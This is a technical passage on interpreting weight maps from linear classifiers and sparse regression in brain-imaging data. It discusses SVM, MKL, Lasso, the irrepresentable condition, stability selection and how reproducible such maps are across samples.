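The comparison between SVM and MKL in the electrode experiment does not isolate the effect of grouping, because the researchers also divided each trial's vector of activity in a channel by the vector's length for MKL only. In the atlas study, this step gave large and small regions an equal chance. In the electrode experiment, all channels had the same number of features, so the step mainly reduced the influence of trials with unusually large activity.

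### Scoring and ranking the channels

The feature-level map has one weight for each time point in each channel. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used cosine similarity to compare this map with the added signal. They also gave each channel a single score and compared the 38 scores with the average height of the signal in each channel. For MKL, the score was the contribution d_c. For the SVM, it was the mean of the absolute weights in the channel. Schrouff, Cremers and colleagues had introduced this measure for brain regions in *Localizing and comparing weight maps generated from linear kernel machine learning models*.

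The researchers also ranked the channels by score, giving the best channel rank 38 and channels without any contribution rank 0. They averaged the ranks over ten rounds of cross-validation. If k channels carried the signal, they marked every channel whose average rank was above 38 − k. A perfect ranking would mark exactly the k channels that carried the signal. The true positive rate is the share of active channels that are marked, and the false positive rate is the share of silent channels that are marked. (The printed formulas use the same count for both rates, but the accompanying explanation implies these definitions.) The researchers also counted false positives among the ten highest-ranked channels, an arbitrary number that is common in publications.

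### What the experiment found

Both classifiers predicted the condition better than chance even at low SNR, as long as enough channels carried the signal. The SVM made no errors in 38 percent of the datasets and MKL in 50 percent. MKL's accuracy was higher than the SVM's by over 5 percentage points in 20 percent of the datasets.

| Mean similarity to the added signal | SVM | MKL |
|---|---|---|
| Per feature | 0.66 | 0.58 |
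| Per channel | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The paper calls this measure a cosine distance but treats higher values as better, so the numbers must be cosine similarities. The SVM's weights matched the signal best when it was strong and present in many channels, while MKL did best when it was strong and present in few, as expected from MKL's penalty.

MKL produced fewer false positives than the SVM. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that both classifiers produced false positives only at low SNR, and that these rarely reached the top ten. They conclude that the weights of linear classifiers can sometimes be trusted as a proxy for the difference between conditions.

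They also tested each channel separately, without a classifier. They averaged each trial's activity over the one-second window and checked whether the median difference between A and B was larger than in 5,000 random reassignments of the labels. The test found every active channel in 60 percent of the datasets and nothing in five datasets. It missed many active channels at low SNR and produced false positives when the SNR was above 4.

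A stronger signal causes false positives in silent channels, probably because of the correction for testing 38 channels. This correction limits the expected share of false positives among all significant results. At the usual 5 percent level, the standard version allows the third-smallest p-value to be at most 3/38 × 0.05 = 0.004, but the 31st-smallest can be as large as 0.041. Once 30 active channels have passed, a modest chance difference is enough for a silent channel to pass too. All 285 datasets also used the same five minutes of noise, so a chance difference in one silent channel could cause a false positive in many of them.

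Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda rightly warn against treating such single-channel tests as the truth. But these false positives come from chance, so a new recording would probably produce them in other channels. The false weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulation came instead from a fixed source of shared noise, and more data made them more significant.

### How well a flat map scores

A similarity of 0.84 seems high, but a map with no information about the signal can score nearly as well. The channel scores are never negative, and neither is the added signal. Consider a flat map that gives all 38 channels the same score. If k channels carry a signal of equal height, its cosine similarity with the signal is

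k / (√38 × √k) = √(k/38) = √S.

This baseline averages 0.69 over the 19 levels of S in the experiment. The real average would be slightly lower, because the height of the step differed between channels. The SVM's score of 0.84 is about halfway between the baseline and a perfect score, and MKL's 0.72 is barely above the baseline.

MKL's maps were probably better than this comparison suggests, because a sparse map loses similarity in a different way. Suppose a map marks only active channels, with equal scores, but never more than ten of them:

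| Active channels | Flat map | Up to ten channels, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 38 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Mean over all 19 levels | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A map with no false positives would average only 0.75, so MKL's 0.72 is consistent with few false positives and many missed channels. The flat map, like the SVM, does best when many channels are active, so part of the SVM's apparent success with distributed signals may come from the measure. Comparing the methods at 2 to 8 active channels, where a flat map does badly and most real datasets lie, would be more informative, but the paper gives only the overall means.

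The feature-level similarities, 0.66 and 0.58, are stronger evidence. Individual weights can be negative, so a classifier that had learned nothing would have a similarity near zero.

For the SVM, taking absolute values is enough to explain the increase in similarity from feature level to channel level. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda take this increase as a sign that grouping improves the match. Suppose half the channels are active and every weight has a random error of the same size. A feature-level similarity of 0.66 then means that the true weights in active channels are 1.24 times the standard deviation of the error. In units of that standard deviation, the average absolute weight is 1.35 in an active channel and 0.80 in a silent one. These scores have a similarity of 0.86 with the signal, even though silent channels score more than half as high as active ones. Averaging the weights with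 their signs would have been a better summary here, because random errors would partly cancel and silent channels would score near zero unless the classifier used them to cancel noise.

The top-ten count also depends on the number of active channels. Any SVM ranking has at least eight silent channels in its top ten when two channels are active, and at most two when 36 are active. The paper's finding that false positives rarely reach the top ten when the signal is distributed is therefore partly due to there being few silent channels. The number of active channels affects the other count too, since a random ranking would already mark a share S of them, or 95 percent when 36 are active.

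### How strength and the number of channels combine

A simple map to compare with the classifiers is the difference between the average A trial and the average B trial. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda don't report its similarity to the signal, but the formula for sampling error from the case of many features gives an estimate. If the noise has variance σ² in each feature, the average B trace has variance of about σ²/56, so the squared height of the step is SNR² × σ²/56. The squared sampling error per feature is σ²(1/60 + 1/56). Inserting both gives

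cos² ≈ S·SNR² / (S·SNR² + 1.93).

| SNR | 2 active channels | 20 active channels | 38 active channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The number of active channels, S, and the SNR affect this map only through S·SNR², so doubling the SNR has the same effect as quadrupling the number of active channels. This explains why a classifier that doesn't favor sparse solutions would do best with strong signals in many channels, even if the channels shared no noise.

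The average over the whole design is about 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the SVM. The estimate of 0.82 is probably somewhat too high, because slow drifts that shift a whole trial add sampling error but don't increase the standard deviation over time. Still, subtracting the averages would probably have shown the signal better than the SVM's weights did.

### Why a stronger signal helps the SVM but not ideal LDA

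A stronger signal reduces sampling error relative to the signal, but it also changes how an SVM treats shared noise. The ideal LDA weights keep the same direction at any signal strength, while the weights of an SVM that separates its training trials perfectly can change direction as the signal grows.

When there are far more features than trials, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. A hard-margin SVM then finds the direction along which the gap between the classes is widest. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) describes an equivalent rule. The SVM's weight vector points along the shortest possible line between a weighted average of the A trials and a weighted average of the B trials, where the weights in each average are not negative and add up to 1.

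Suppose every A trial is a common mean plus a signal cδ plus noise, and every B trial is the same mean plus noise. The number c sets the strength of the signal, and the noise stays the same as c changes, just as in the electrode experiment. Each weighted average of A trials contains the full signal cδ, since the weights add up to 1. The SVM's weights are therefore proportional to

cδ + e,

where e is a weighted average of the noise in the A trials minus a weighted average of the noise in the B trials. Let R be the largest distance between the noise of any A trial and the noise of any B trial. The vector e can't be longer than R, so when c‖δ‖ is larger than R, the angle θ between the weights and the signal satisfies

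sin θ ≤ R / (c‖δ‖).

As the signal grows, R stays the same and the angle shrinks toward zero.

This is because the gap is the separation of the class means along a direction minus the spread of the noise. Turning away from δ to cancel noise can widen the gap only by a limited amount, because there is only so much noise to cancel. But turning also reduces the separation by c‖δ‖(1 − cos θ), which grows without limit as the signal gets stronger. LDA instead maximizes a ratio, the squared difference between the means divided by the noise variance. Halving the noise variance doubles this ratio whether the signal is weak or strong, so turning away from δ to cancel noise can still increase the ratio when the signal is strong.

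Haufe and colleagues' two channels show the difference. The normal distribution has no largest value, so suppose instead that each class fills an ellipse that extends three standard deviations from its mean in every direction. For a direction u of length one, the gap is c·uᵀδ − 6√(uᵀΣu). Setting its derivative to zero gives weights proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, with λ = g·s/6,

where g is the width of the gap and s is the noise standard deviation along the weights. This is the formula for LDA with an L2 penalty, and the penalty grows with the gap.

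| Difference between the class means in channel 1 | Weight of the silent channel, if channel 1 has 1 | Cosine with δ, SVM | Cosine with δ, ideal LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

At a difference of 4, the two ellipses barely separate and the SVM has almost the same weights as LDA. The map becomes good only at a difference of about 12, or 12 times the noise standard deviation in channel 1. By then the classifier is almost never wrong, so accuracy stops improving long before the map does.

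*Large dimensional analysis of general margin based classification methods* (Huang, 2019) found weights of the same form for a family of classifiers that includes the SVM and logistic regression. The result applies when the numbers of features and cases are both large and a few directions carry shared noise. On average, the weights are (ξΣ + λI)⁻¹ times the mean difference, where λ is now the penalty the researcher chose and ξ depends on the classifier and the data. The actual weights also include random error.

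### How far the argument applies to the experiment

The SVM in the electrode experiment had a setting, C, that determines how heavily it penalizes training trials inside the margin or on the wrong side. Carmichael and Marron prove that the SVM is identical to a hard-margin SVM once C exceeds 2/G², where G is the width of the gap. A stronger signal widens the gap and lowers this threshold, so the argument applies at any fixed C once the signal is strong enough. They also show that when C is very small and the classes are the same size, the SVM's weights are exactly the difference between the class averages.

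Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda chose C by cross-validation from six values between 0.01 and 1,000. Even at C = 0.01, the SVM has a hard margin if the gap is wider than √(2/0.01), or about 14. With independent noise of variance 1 in 38,038 features and about 104 training trials, the gap would be about 38 without any signal. Correlated noise narrows the gap, but the SVM probably had a hard margin at every value of C they tried.

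The limit R is too pessimistic for most datasets, because e averages the noise of several trials and is usually much shorter than R. This advantage shrinks as the signal grows. The SVM minimizes the squared length of cδ + e, which is c²‖δ‖² + 2c·δᵀe + ‖e‖². When c is very large, the middle term matters most, and the shortest line typically ends at just one A trial and one B trial, the two closest together along δ, so e contains the noise of only those two trials. The difference between the class averages averages the noise of all 116 trials, so it usually approaches δ faster than the SVM's weights do.

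The vector e also explains a result about accuracy. Nakayama (2026), in *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, studied a hard-margin SVM with a fixed number of cases and a growing number of features, where a few directions of shared noise carry a substantial part of the total variance. The error rate then doesn't fall to zero, and shared noise can cause errors even when its direction is perpendicular to δ. This happens because e contains shared noise from the training cases, so shared noise in a new case changes the classifier's output. Shared noise stops causing this problem when ‖δ‖² is far larger than the total noise variance. In the electrode experiment, a step of 0.84 standard deviations in all 38 channels has a squared length of only about 0.7 times that variance, so shared noise could still have distorted the SVM's weights at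 the highest SNR.

The argument also depends on a limited number of trials. With normal noise, R keeps growing as trials are added. If the number of features stays fixed, the classes eventually overlap and no hard margin exists. The weights of an SVM without a penalty then approach the LDA weights, and a stronger signal no longer changes their direction.

### What stayed the same in all 285 datasets

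The experiment varied the strength of the signal and the number of channels, but several other conditions that affect a weight map stayed fixed:

- All datasets used noise from the same patient, with the same correlations between channels.
- The signal always increased activity and never decreased it.
- It had the same shape and timing in every active channel.
- All active channels had the same SNR.
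- The active channels were in pseudo-random positions, while real responses often occur in neighboring electrodes, which tend to share noise.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they did not vary the correlations between channels, and they expect brain scans to have smoother noise than electrode recordings. The paper doesn't report the correlations either, so the experiment can't show how much noise there was for the classifier to cancel. If the channels shared little noise, the good maps at high SNR would only show that sampling error had become small.

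The sign of the signal can matter just as much. In the example of 38 invented channels with noise correlations of 0.3, ideal LDA weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with a signal that raised activity in 36 channels. If the signal instead raised activity in 18 of these channels and lowered it equally in the other 18, its entries would add up to zero. It would then meet the eigenvector condition and the map would be perfect, even though the number of active channels and the size of the SNR in each one would be the same. Real brain responses can go in both directions. Earlier analyses of the arithmetic recordings from 2016 found that activity during calculation rose in one part of the parietal cortex and fell in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in memory.

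A researcher with real data doesn't know the SNR or the number of active channels. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda suggest estimating them indirectly, by testing each channel separately and comparing the accuracy of a sparse and a non-sparse classifier. If MKL is clearly more accurate than an SVM, for example, the signal is probably concentrated in few channels. In the atlas study, Schrouff and colleagues also recommend separate tests, because a researcher can't tell from the classifier alone why a region has a high weight.

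## A few active regions among thousands of correlated voxels

The features in the electrode recordings were already grouped by channel, so sparse MKL could drop whole channels. A brain scan has 20,000 to 50,000 voxels and no such groups. Researchers typically have a few hundred scans, expect only a few regions to respond to a task, and want to know which ones. An L1 penalty seems well suited to this because it sets most weights to exactly zero, but whether the remaining weights mark the right voxels depends on the number of active voxels, the noise and the correlations between voxels.

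Most research on this question takes the true signal to be w*, the coefficient vector that generates the outcome, rather than the difference signal δ. A feature is active here if its coefficient in w* is nonzero, whether or not the feature differs between the classes.

The standard method is the Lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996. It chooses the weights that minimize

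½ · (mean squared error) + λ Σ |w_j|.

The penalty grows by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero. The fit improves at a rate set by the feature's covariance with the residual, the part of the outcome that the model doesn't yet explain. A feature therefore stays out of the model if the absolute value of this covariance is at most λ. With class labels, researchers can use the logistic loss instead of squared error, and similar conditions for success apply.

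### How many observations the Lasso needs

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and k of the p features are active. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, proved that the Lasso then needs about

n = 2k log(p − k)

observations. With more data and a suitable λ, it finds exactly the active features, all with the right sign, provided their coefficients are not too small. With less data, it fails whatever λ the researcher chooses. Both results are limits for large problems. For 10,000 features, the formula gives about 370 observations if 20 features are active and 3,700 if 200 are active. An earlier version of the proof, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, adds k + 1 to the formula, which raises the numbers to about 390 and 3,880.

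The number of inactive features hardly matters. With 100,000 features instead of 10,000, finding 20 active ones takes about 460 observations instead of 370.

A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. The penalty shrinks each of the k active weights by about λ, so the residual still contains λ times a sum of k independent features. In n observations, the chance covariance between an inactive feature and this sum, multiplied by λ, has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/n). The largest of p − k such covariances is about √(2 log(p − k)) standard deviations. The penalty keeps every inactive weight at zero only if this maximum is below λ, which requires n to be larger than 2k log(p − k). Since λ cancels, the limit applies for any choice of λ, even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

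Noise in the outcome also sets a minimum size for detectable coefficients, because λ must be large enough to exclude features that correlate with the noise by chance. With 1,000 observations, 20 active features among 10,000, and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same kind of calculation gives a λ of about 0.17. Active features with coefficients smaller than this usually get a weight of zero.

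The Lasso loses its advantage when many features are active. In one of Wainwright's simulations, 40 percent of the features were active. With 512 features, the most he used in that simulation, the threshold is about 2,550 observations, or five times the number of features. With that much data, a researcher could estimate all the weights without a penalty. Searching through every set of features would require fewer observations if the coefficients are large enough, but the search time grows exponentially with the number of features. Wainwright reports that when only a tiny share of features is active, no algorithm can do much better than the Lasso.

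In these results, a map with a single error counts as a failure. In *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) instead calculated the share of active voxels that a simple selection rule finds. They studied programs that reconstruct a picture from a brain scan. A linear model predicts many image features from the voxels, and for each feature the rule keeps the voxels that correlate most strongly with it.

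In their model, the voxels are independent, all active voxels have equal coefficients, and the total signal has variance 1. The noise has standard deviation σ. Each active voxel's covariance with the outcome is then

√(n / (k(1 + σ²)))

standard errors from zero, so it gets harder to find as the signal spreads over more voxels or the noise increases. The table applies their formula to a study with a fifth as many observations as voxels, in which the researcher keeps as many voxels as are really active.

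| Share of voxels that are active | Active voxels found, σ = 0.1 | Active voxels found, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 4% |
| 10% | 35% | 11% |

A random choice would find 1 percent in the first row and 10 percent in the second. At σ = 5, even a very sparse signal is therefore nearly undetectable, and finding 88 percent of it would take about 26 times as many observations.

Otsuka and colleagues estimate from repeated viewings of the same pictures that real brain scans have a σ of about 5. When they trained models on 150 to 1,200 pictures, sparse regression predicted the features of an image-recognition network only slightly better than ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty). It did no better than ridge regression on features from CLIP, a model of images and text whose features researchers often regard as distributed. They conclude that less noisy measurements would help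 more than sparsity.

### An inactive feature that replaces an active one

With correlated features, the Lasso can choose the wrong ones even when data are unlimited. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, demonstrate this with three features of variance 1. Features 1 and 2 are independent, and

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is independent noise. The outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, so feature 3 is inactive. The Lasso's weights for unlimited data can be worked out by hand:

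| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (inactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

As the penalty decreases, the inactive feature is the first to get a nonzero weight, and its weight returns to zero only when the penalty reaches zero. At λ = 0.67, the map includes features 2 and 3 but not feature 1.

This happens because feature 3 is a cheap substitute. One unit of weight on it does almost the same work as ⅔ of a unit on each of the active features, which would cost 4/3 units. The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. If T is the set of active features and N the rest, every entry of

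Σ_NT Σ_TT⁻¹ sign(w*_T)

must lie between −1 and 1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Zhao and Yu prove that for a fixed number of features this is almost exactly the condition under which the Lasso selects the right ones as data accumulate. In the example, the entry is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. If the coefficients were −2 and 3, it would be −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the Lasso would find the right features.

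Judged by δ, choosing feature 3 would not be an error, because its covariance with the outcome is 3.3, compared with 2 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2. The Lasso is wrong here only if the researcher wants to know which features generate the outcome.

Zhao and Yu checked how often randomly generated covariance matrices meet the condition when all coefficients are positive. With 32 features, 83 percent of the matrices met it when 4 features were active, but only 22 percent when 8 were. With 256 features, 20 percent met it when 32 were active, and none of 1,000 met it when 64 were.

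The condition can hold even when features are correlated. Zhao and Yu show that it holds when all pairs of features have the same positive correlation, and when the features lie on a line and the correlation falls by a constant factor with each step. In brain images, smoothing can break the condition. If a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one voxel smooths independent noise, neighboring voxels have a correlation of 0.78 and voxels two steps apart have a correlation of 0.37. For an inactive voxel between two active ones with positive coefficients, the entry is 2 × 0.78/(1 + 0.37) = 1.14, so the Lasso picks the inactive voxel too. With a standard deviation of half a voxel, the entry is 0.72 and the condition holds.

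### Clustering neighboring voxels and repeating the fit

Active voxels also compete with one another. When a region contains many nearly identical voxels, the Lasso keeps an arbitrary few, and it can never select more voxels than there are observations. *Small-sample Brain Mapping* addresses both problems by averaging neighboring voxels and by fitting the model many times on altered data. The procedure has six steps:

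1. Draw a random 75 percent of the observations.
2. Multiply each voxel by either 1 or 0.5, chosen at random.
3. Merge neighboring voxels with similar activity into clusters, and replace each cluster with its average.
4. Fit the Lasso to the cluster averages.
5. Mark every voxel in a cluster with a nonzero weight.
6. Repeat all this 200 times, and score each voxel by the share of repetitions that marked it.

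Without the clustering, this procedure is the randomized Lasso, a form of stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. Multiplying a feature by 0.5 doubles the weight it needs to make the same contribution, and so doubles its penalty. The random rescaling in step 2 therefore changes which features can replace others at a lower penalty. In the example with three features, with a small λ and plenty of data, features 1 and 2 enter the model in every repetition, and feature 3 enters in about three quarters of them. A cutoff of 0.9 on the score would therefore remove feature 3, the false positive.

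Rescaling does not help enough with large groups of similar voxels. If the Lasso keeps one of eight interchangeable voxels at random, each gets a score of about one eighth, and in larger groups the scores fall as low as those of inactive voxels. Clustering lets the whole group enter the model together.

It also reduces the amount of data needed. In the paper's simulation, 64 of 2,048 voxels are active, and about 1,000 observations are needed according to Wainwright's formula if the voxels are independent. If the active voxels make up 8 of 256 clusters, and the cluster averages are independent, the number falls to about 90.

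The clusters rarely match the active regions exactly. But each repetition draws new clusters, so a voxel in the middle of an active region is in a selected cluster more often than one at its edge. The scores can therefore outline regions smaller than a cluster.

### Tests on simulated and real scans

*Small-sample Brain Mapping* simulated a grid of 32 × 64 voxels with smoothed random noise. The 64 active voxels formed patches of equal size, had coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2, and explained 80 percent of the variance in the outcome. The researchers fitted the models to 128 or 256 observations and compared the new method with separate tests of each voxel, the randomized Lasso, and the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties.

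They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked voxels that are active, recall is the share of active voxels that the map marks, and the curve shows both for every possible cutoff. A score of 1 means that some cutoff separates active and inactive voxels perfectly. The researchers considered scores above 0.95 nearly perfect and scores above 0.75 usable. (They give 0.5 as the chance level, but for a standard precision-recall curve it would be the share of active voxels, 3 percent.)

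| Active patches | Smoothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | None | No method works well; the new method partly recovers very large patches from 256 observations |
| Small | Slight | The elastic net and randomized Lasso can find the patches |
| 8 or more voxels | About one voxel | The new method is best over a large range |
| Small | Strong | No method works well |
| Large | Strong | Separate tests of each voxel are best |

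Slight correlation between neighboring voxels improved the maps because the active voxels were also neighbors. With strong smoothing and large patches, the voxels were too similar for any sparse method to distinguish. The tests of individual voxels did well there because a smooth image has few independent places where a false positive can occur. Although these tests measure association rather than coefficients, they came closest to the truth for outcomes.

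Choosing new clusters in every repetition was important. Even completely random clusters worked better than one fixed set learned from the data. With only 128 observations, however, it was difficult to choose the new method's settings by cross-validation.

The researchers tested the maps from real scans indirectly, by training a classifier on the highest-scoring voxels to tell which of two kinds of object a person was looking at. Voxels from the new method gave significantly more accurate predictions than voxels from separate tests. This is weak evidence for the map, since an accurate classifier can still contain many false positives, including suppressors.

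*Randomized Structural Sparsity via Constrained Block Subsampling for Improved Sensitivity* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) proposed a faster variant that clusters the voxels only once. Each repetition uses half the observations and a tenth of the voxels, drawn in small blocks. The method averages the drawn voxels within each cluster and gives these averages to a Lasso-type classifier. If the classifier selects a cluster, only the drawn voxels in that cluster gain a point. The final map can therefore show just part of a cluster as active, even though the clusters are fixed.

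The simulation had 50 patients and 50 controls, with 27,884 voxels, of which 383 in five patches were active. The new variant and the older clustering method found more of the active voxels than the alternatives did, with few false positives. The test was easier than real data in one respect, because the inactive voxels contained only random noise and shared no disturbance with the active ones.

In three of the patches, the sum of three voxels, one from each patch, was above 1 in patients and below 1 in controls. Wang and colleagues call these patterns multivariate. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each of these voxels also has a mean of 0.69 in patients and −0.27 in controls. Every active voxel therefore differs in mean between the groups, and a test of that voxel alone could detect the difference.

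The methods selected very different numbers of voxels on real scans of one person viewing cats and houses. Wang and colleagues estimated the false positives with a permutation test, which repeats the selection after shuffling the labels.

| Method | Voxels marked | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained block subsampling | 1,247 | 23 |
| Clustering in every repetition | 116 | 0 |
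| Randomized L1 logistic regression | 1,333 | 224 |
| SVM with L2 penalty | 1,499 | 204 |
| Separate t-tests | 1,045 | 151 |

The new variant marked about ten times as many voxels as the older clustering method, with an estimated false positive share of only 2 percent. A classifier that used only the voxels the older method had left out was 97 percent accurate, so at least some of those voxels were informative. But the false positive estimate relies on shuffled labels, which can detect only false positives that arise by chance. Because shuffling also removes the signal that suppressors help to clean up, the test can miss suppressors that would appear in the map with the real labels.

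### Agreement between 14 research centers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Structural Sparsity based Support Identification*, then tested whether the maps agree across independent groups of people. They used scans from 14 centers, covering 360 people with autism and 403 without, and made a separate map for each center from about 55 people. The table shows the results for scans of brain structure, with ranges across centers and settings.

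| Method | Voxels marked per center | Shared by at least 9 centers | Shared by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate t-tests | 954–23,643 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 logistic regression | 1–455 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 logistic regression | 9,508–16,438 | 703–3,430 | 0–2 |
| Randomized L1 logistic regression | 8,009–14,572 | 1,101–5,924 | 0–1 |
| Constrained block subsampling | 7,547–10,477 | 6,420–6,643 | 1,432–1,586 |

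The plain L1 penalty was extremely unstable. It marked a single voxel at one center and more than 400 at another, and no voxel appeared in the maps of nine centers. Repeating the fit helped, and adding clusters helped far more. In scans of brain activity, constrained block subsampling found 645 to 857 voxels shared by all centers, while no other method found more than 24.

This agreement doesn't prove that the shared voxels differ between people with and without autism. Because all brains have a similar anatomy, a method that favors certain places, such as those that vary more between people, would also produce overlapping maps. The true voxels are unknown, and Wang and colleagues treat a voxel as more credible the more centers select it. This can mislead, because in Haufe and colleagues' simulation the false weights in the upper right corner were among the most stable in the map.

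### Accuracy, stability and what they can guarantee

Researchers usually choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validated accuracy, which is often a poor guide to the quality of the map. Wang and colleagues classified scans of chess masters who were either solving a problem or looking at an empty board. A classifier could be nearly 100 percent accurate with a few of the right voxels or with many irrelevant ones, so they could not use accuracy to choose the cutoff. In a gambling experiment in *Small-sample Brain Mapping*, cross-validation selected an elastic net with 90 percent of the weight on the L1 penalty, and the resulting map showed single scattered voxels.

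According to Kia, Rasmussen and colleagues found in 2012 that there is a trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the reproducibility of its map, and they therefore used both to choose a model. Kia proposes something similar and splits the quality of a map into two factors. Let m be the average of the maps from several samples, each scaled to length one. The average cosine similarity of the maps with the truth then equals

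(length of m) × (cosine similarity of m with the truth).

The length of m measures reproducibility, because it is 1 if all maps are the same and smaller if they differ. Kia calls the other factor representativeness. The formula works with either the ideal weights or δ as the truth.

Two earlier examples show why both factors matter. If the Lasso keeps one of eight interchangeable voxels at random, the reproducibility is 1/√8 = 0.35, but the average map is exactly right. For the ideal weights in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the reproducibility is 1, but the cosine similarity with δ is 0.45. Averaging over many samples removes the error from a sparse model's arbitrary choices, but not the error from shared noise. A map that doesn't depend on the data is perfectly reproducible, so reproducibility can't be the only criterion.

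Under some assumptions, stability does limit the number of false positives. Suppose the Lasso selects q of p features from a random half of the data, and picks any given inactive feature with a probability of at most q/p, as a random choice would. Two separate halves are independent, so both select this feature with a probability of at most (q/p)². If a share τ of all half-samples selects the feature, then both halves must select it in at least a share 2τ − 1 of the splits. The probability of reaching this share is at most (q/p)²/(2τ − 1). Adding this up over all features gives the limit that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved:

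expected number of false positives ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p).

With 10,000 features, 50 selected from each half-sample and a cutoff of τ = 0.9, the limit is 2,500/8,000, or about 0.3 false positives in the whole map.

Correlation can violate the guarantee's assumption about inactive features. In Zhao and Yu's example, given enough data, the Lasso without rescaling selects the inactive feature from nearly every half-sample, so the feature passes any cutoff. An inactive voxel next to an active one can pass for the same reason. The guarantee therefore limits false positives that arise by chance, but not those caused by correlation. Wang and colleagues expect their variant to limit false positives in a similar way, but leave a proof of the exact limit to future work.

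Clustering also changes what can be guaranteed. If a selected cluster contains one active voxel and seven inactive ones, selecting the cluster is correct, but a map of single voxels shows seven false positives. A realistic guarantee would count a marked voxel as an error only if no active voxel lies within about one cluster width of it. This is precise enough to identify which brain region is involved, but not to plan surgery.

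## Brain connections and behavior in 5,260 children

The true signal is usually unknown in real recordings, so researchers can't compare a map with it. They can still check whether they get the same map from a second group of people, and whether the model behind it predicts well. Researchers have tried both checks on thousands of people, using models that predict test scores from brain scans.

The features in these studies are functional connections. Each one is the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions while a person rests in the scanner. The models predict a score instead of a class. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases with one model, in which each feature is a baseline, plus a coefficient times the target, plus noise. If g is the vector of these coefficients, the ideal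 weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹g. For two classes coded 0 and 1, g is the difference signal δ, and for a continuous score it is the average change in each feature per point. Shared noise therefore distorts the weights in the same way in both cases.

### Comparing the maps from two halves

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used scans of healthy young adults, with 70,500 connections per person. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half and compared the two weight maps. They repeated this 100 times for each of three measures of cognition.

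Their measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC). For maps f₁ and f₂ with K features,

ICC = Σ (f₁ₖ − f̄)(f₂ₖ − f̄) / (K·s²),

where f̄ and s² are the mean and variance of all the values in both maps together. The ICC is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also drops when the maps differ in scale. If one map averages zero and the other is exactly twice as large, their correlation is 1 but their ICC is 0.8. When each map is a stable part plus sampling error of the same size, the ICC is the stable part's share of the map's variance.

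The models predicted cognition modestly, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between predicted and actual scores, but the ICC of the weights stayed below 0.3. The ICC was about 0.5 for models that predicted sex, a classification problem with a stronger signal. Converting weights to activation patterns, avoiding sparse penalties and doubling the sample each helped a little. Even with halves of 400 people, the ICC for cognition stayed below 0.4.

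Tian and Zalesky also warn against the common shortcut of comparing maps from different rounds of one cross-validation. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. If a map is an average over people, as a map of covariances is, the sampling errors of two such maps have a correlation of 8/9, or 0.89, so a map of pure noise would look highly reliable.

### Thousands of children instead of hundreds

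Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test on a much larger sample of 5,260 unrelated children from a study at 21 sites in the United States. They divided each brain into 419 regions and used the 87,571 connections between pairs of regions to predict 36 measures: 16 of cognition, 9 of personality traits related to impulsivity, and 11 of mental health.

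They combined the sites into ten clusters and put five in each half, which can be done in 126 ways. Children from the same site were always in the same half, so a quirk of one scanner could not make the two maps agree.

The researchers compared four models. Kernel ridge regression predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar connections, and the researchers could rewrite it as a linear model with one weight per connection. Linear ridge regression and the Lasso are also linear. A random forest averages many small decision trees and is not linear, so its activation pattern describes only the linear part of what it has learned. For comparison, the researchers tested the relation between each connection and each score separately, without a model.

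The table gives the average ICC with about 2,630 children in each half. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Method | Accuracy, cognition | ICC of weights, cognition | ICC of patterns, cognition | ICC of patterns, personality | ICC of patterns, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
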